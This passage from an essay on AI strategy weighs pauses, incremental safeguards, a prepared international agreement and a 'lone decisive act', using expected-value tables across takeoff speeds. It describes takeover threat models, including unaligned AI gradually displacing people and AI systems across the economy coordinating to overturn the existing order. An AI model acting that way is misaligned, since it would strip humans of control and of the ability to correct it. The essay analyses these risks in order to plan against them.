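Timing is another difficulty. When Greenblatt discussed having an extra half-year or more with AI at this level, a contributor to MIRI's essay replied that this was the hardest point in the whole story to get a pause. By then AI would be enormously valuable, and the race would be at its closest. If AI were also progressing at 20 times the old pace, inspectors would have to test the leading model every nine days to catch each advance that used to take half a year. Governments would need to agree on the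 level, the tests and the response while AI was still well below that level.

### Partial steps towards a decisive agreement

Much of that preparation consists of partial steps that incremental strategists already favour. Better computer security, records of who owns advanced chips, and agreements that let two companies inspect each other would all be useful even without a treaty, and would save months if governments decided they wanted one. In this combined strategy, the incremental steps provide the tools and evidence, and a single agreement then ends the period of danger.

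The story behind Plan A depends on this sequence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, several "Mythos moments" in the late 2020s convince the American government that the situation is getting out of control. The phrase refers to the hacking model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. Analysts warn that China will carry on if America slows down alone, so the government seeks a joint system of regulation.

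This is plausible, but the warnings would have to come early enough and be alarming enough without being catastrophic. Christiano wrote in 2022 that in 2019 he had given humanity about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, but that Covid had made him less confident. People might also get used to the warnings, since each incident that ended without serious harm would make it easier to argue that the next one would too.

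The preparation might also reduce the pressure for an agreement. If AI repaired enough software to prevent a major attack, governments would have one fewer reason to act. The preparation is still worthwhile, because nobody should want computers to stay insecure so that a disaster can persuade politicians. But supporters of an agreement can't assume that success with the early steps will lead to the last one.

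### A long and precarious delay

One participant in the 2025 discussion imagined that a gradual takeoff might give humanity another 10 to 50 years in a precarious position. The participant thought it more than 60% likely that by the end of 50 years, AI would be running everything without being robustly aligned and would be gradually displacing people.

Humans could lose control to AI without an attack. Companies that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that waited for human managers, and governments might come to depend on AI for tax revenue, policing and defence. No single decision would end human control, but people could eventually find that they had no practical way to take it back.

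Larsen objects that "gradual disempowerment", the usual name for this worry, covers several different scenarios, some of which make no sense. He also thinks they need very different solutions. If the AI systems running the economy have goals of their own, the solution is better alignment. If they faithfully obey a few owners who no longer need anyone else's work, better alignment won't help, and people would need political protection instead.

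A long decline could also end abruptly. By 2021 Kokotajlo thought the most plausible disaster would look much like a revolution, with AI systems throughout the economy joining together to overturn the existing order. In that case, slow progress would have given the AI systems more positions from which to act.

Delay is worth the risk only if the chance of losing control in the meantime is low enough. Suppose that building superintelligence now would have a 50% chance of ending well, and that ten more years of research would raise this to 80%. If each of those years carries a 2% risk of losing control, the chance of getting through all ten is about 82%, and the overall chance of success is 65%, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 5%, the chance of getting through all ten falls to 60% and the overall chance of success falls to 48%, slightly worse than with no delay.

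The annual risk therefore matters as much as the length of the delay. It would probably be low if governments kept AI too weak to overpower anyone, and much higher if they let it take over the economy and the armed forces while they waited.

### Choosing a plan when the speed is unknown

Nobody can wait to learn how fast takeoff will be before choosing a strategy, because most plans need years of preparation. One forum commenter gave an example of how to choose. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a slow takeoff and a 20% chance of a fast one. Plan A works 50% of the time in a slow takeoff and never in a fast one. Plan B works 5% of the time at either speed.

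Plan A has a 40% chance of success overall (80% of 50%), compared with 5% for Plan B. Plan A is better as long as the chance of a slow takeoff is above 10%. Someone fairly sure that takeoff will be fast could therefore still be right to prepare for a slow one, because preparation might make much difference only in that case.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. It justifies preparing for the case where people can help most, but it doesn't make that case more likely. Christiano warned in 2022 against assuming that alignment would turn out to be easy just because there seemed to be no hope otherwise. People who assume this usually guess wrong about what will make it easy.

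Considering intermediate takeoff speeds can change which plan is best. The table uses invented chances of success for three plans. One of them, the prepared agreement, combines partial steps with a treaty that governments are ready to sign.

| Plan | Slow | Intermediate | Fast | Overall if 80/10/10 | Overall if 30/50/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial steps only | 50% | 15% | 0% | 41.5% | 22.5% |
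| Prepared agreement | 40% | 30% | 5% | 35.5% | 28% |
| Lone decisive act | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last two columns give the overall chance of success for different beliefs about speed, listed in the order slow, intermediate and fast. Someone confident of a slow takeoff should choose partial steps alone, since negotiating a treaty takes effort away from those steps. Someone who thinks an intermediate takeoff most likely should choose the prepared agreement. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, the prepared agreement becomes the better choice when the chance of an intermediate one passes 34%. Other people would put different numbers in the table, but a plan that isn't the best for either a slow or a fast takeoff can easily be the best overall.

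People can also pursue several plans at once, which looks attractive if the plans don't interfere with each other. In the commenter's example, suppose different groups pursue Plans A and B, and the plans succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is then 52.5% in a slow takeoff and 5% in a fast one, or 43% overall, compared with 40% for Plan A alone.

But suppose Plan B is a lone decisive act, and preparing it frightens other laboratories into racing, as Critch feared. If this cuts Plan A's chance in a slow takeoff from 50% to 45%, the combined total is only about 39%, which is worse than having no Plan B. Any loss of more than about four points cancels the benefit. When one plan is much more promising than the other, even slight harm to the better plan outweighs most of what the weaker one could add.

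Decisive and incremental strategies can also undermine each other. A government that promised a worldwide halt might stop research that would have made AI safer, and better defences would make a later pivotal act harder. Computer security is unusual because it helps almost every plan that doesn't depend on breaking into other people's computers, which is a good reason to start with it.

Better forecasts of takeoff speed would help little at present, because they are valuable only to someone with a good plan for each speed, and nobody has a good plan for a fast takeoff. Someone who knew the speed in advance and always chose the better of the commenter's two plans would raise the chance of success only from 40% to 41%, because Plan B is so weak. If researchers found a plan with a 30% chance of working in a fast takeoff, the same knowledge would raise the chance of success to 46%.
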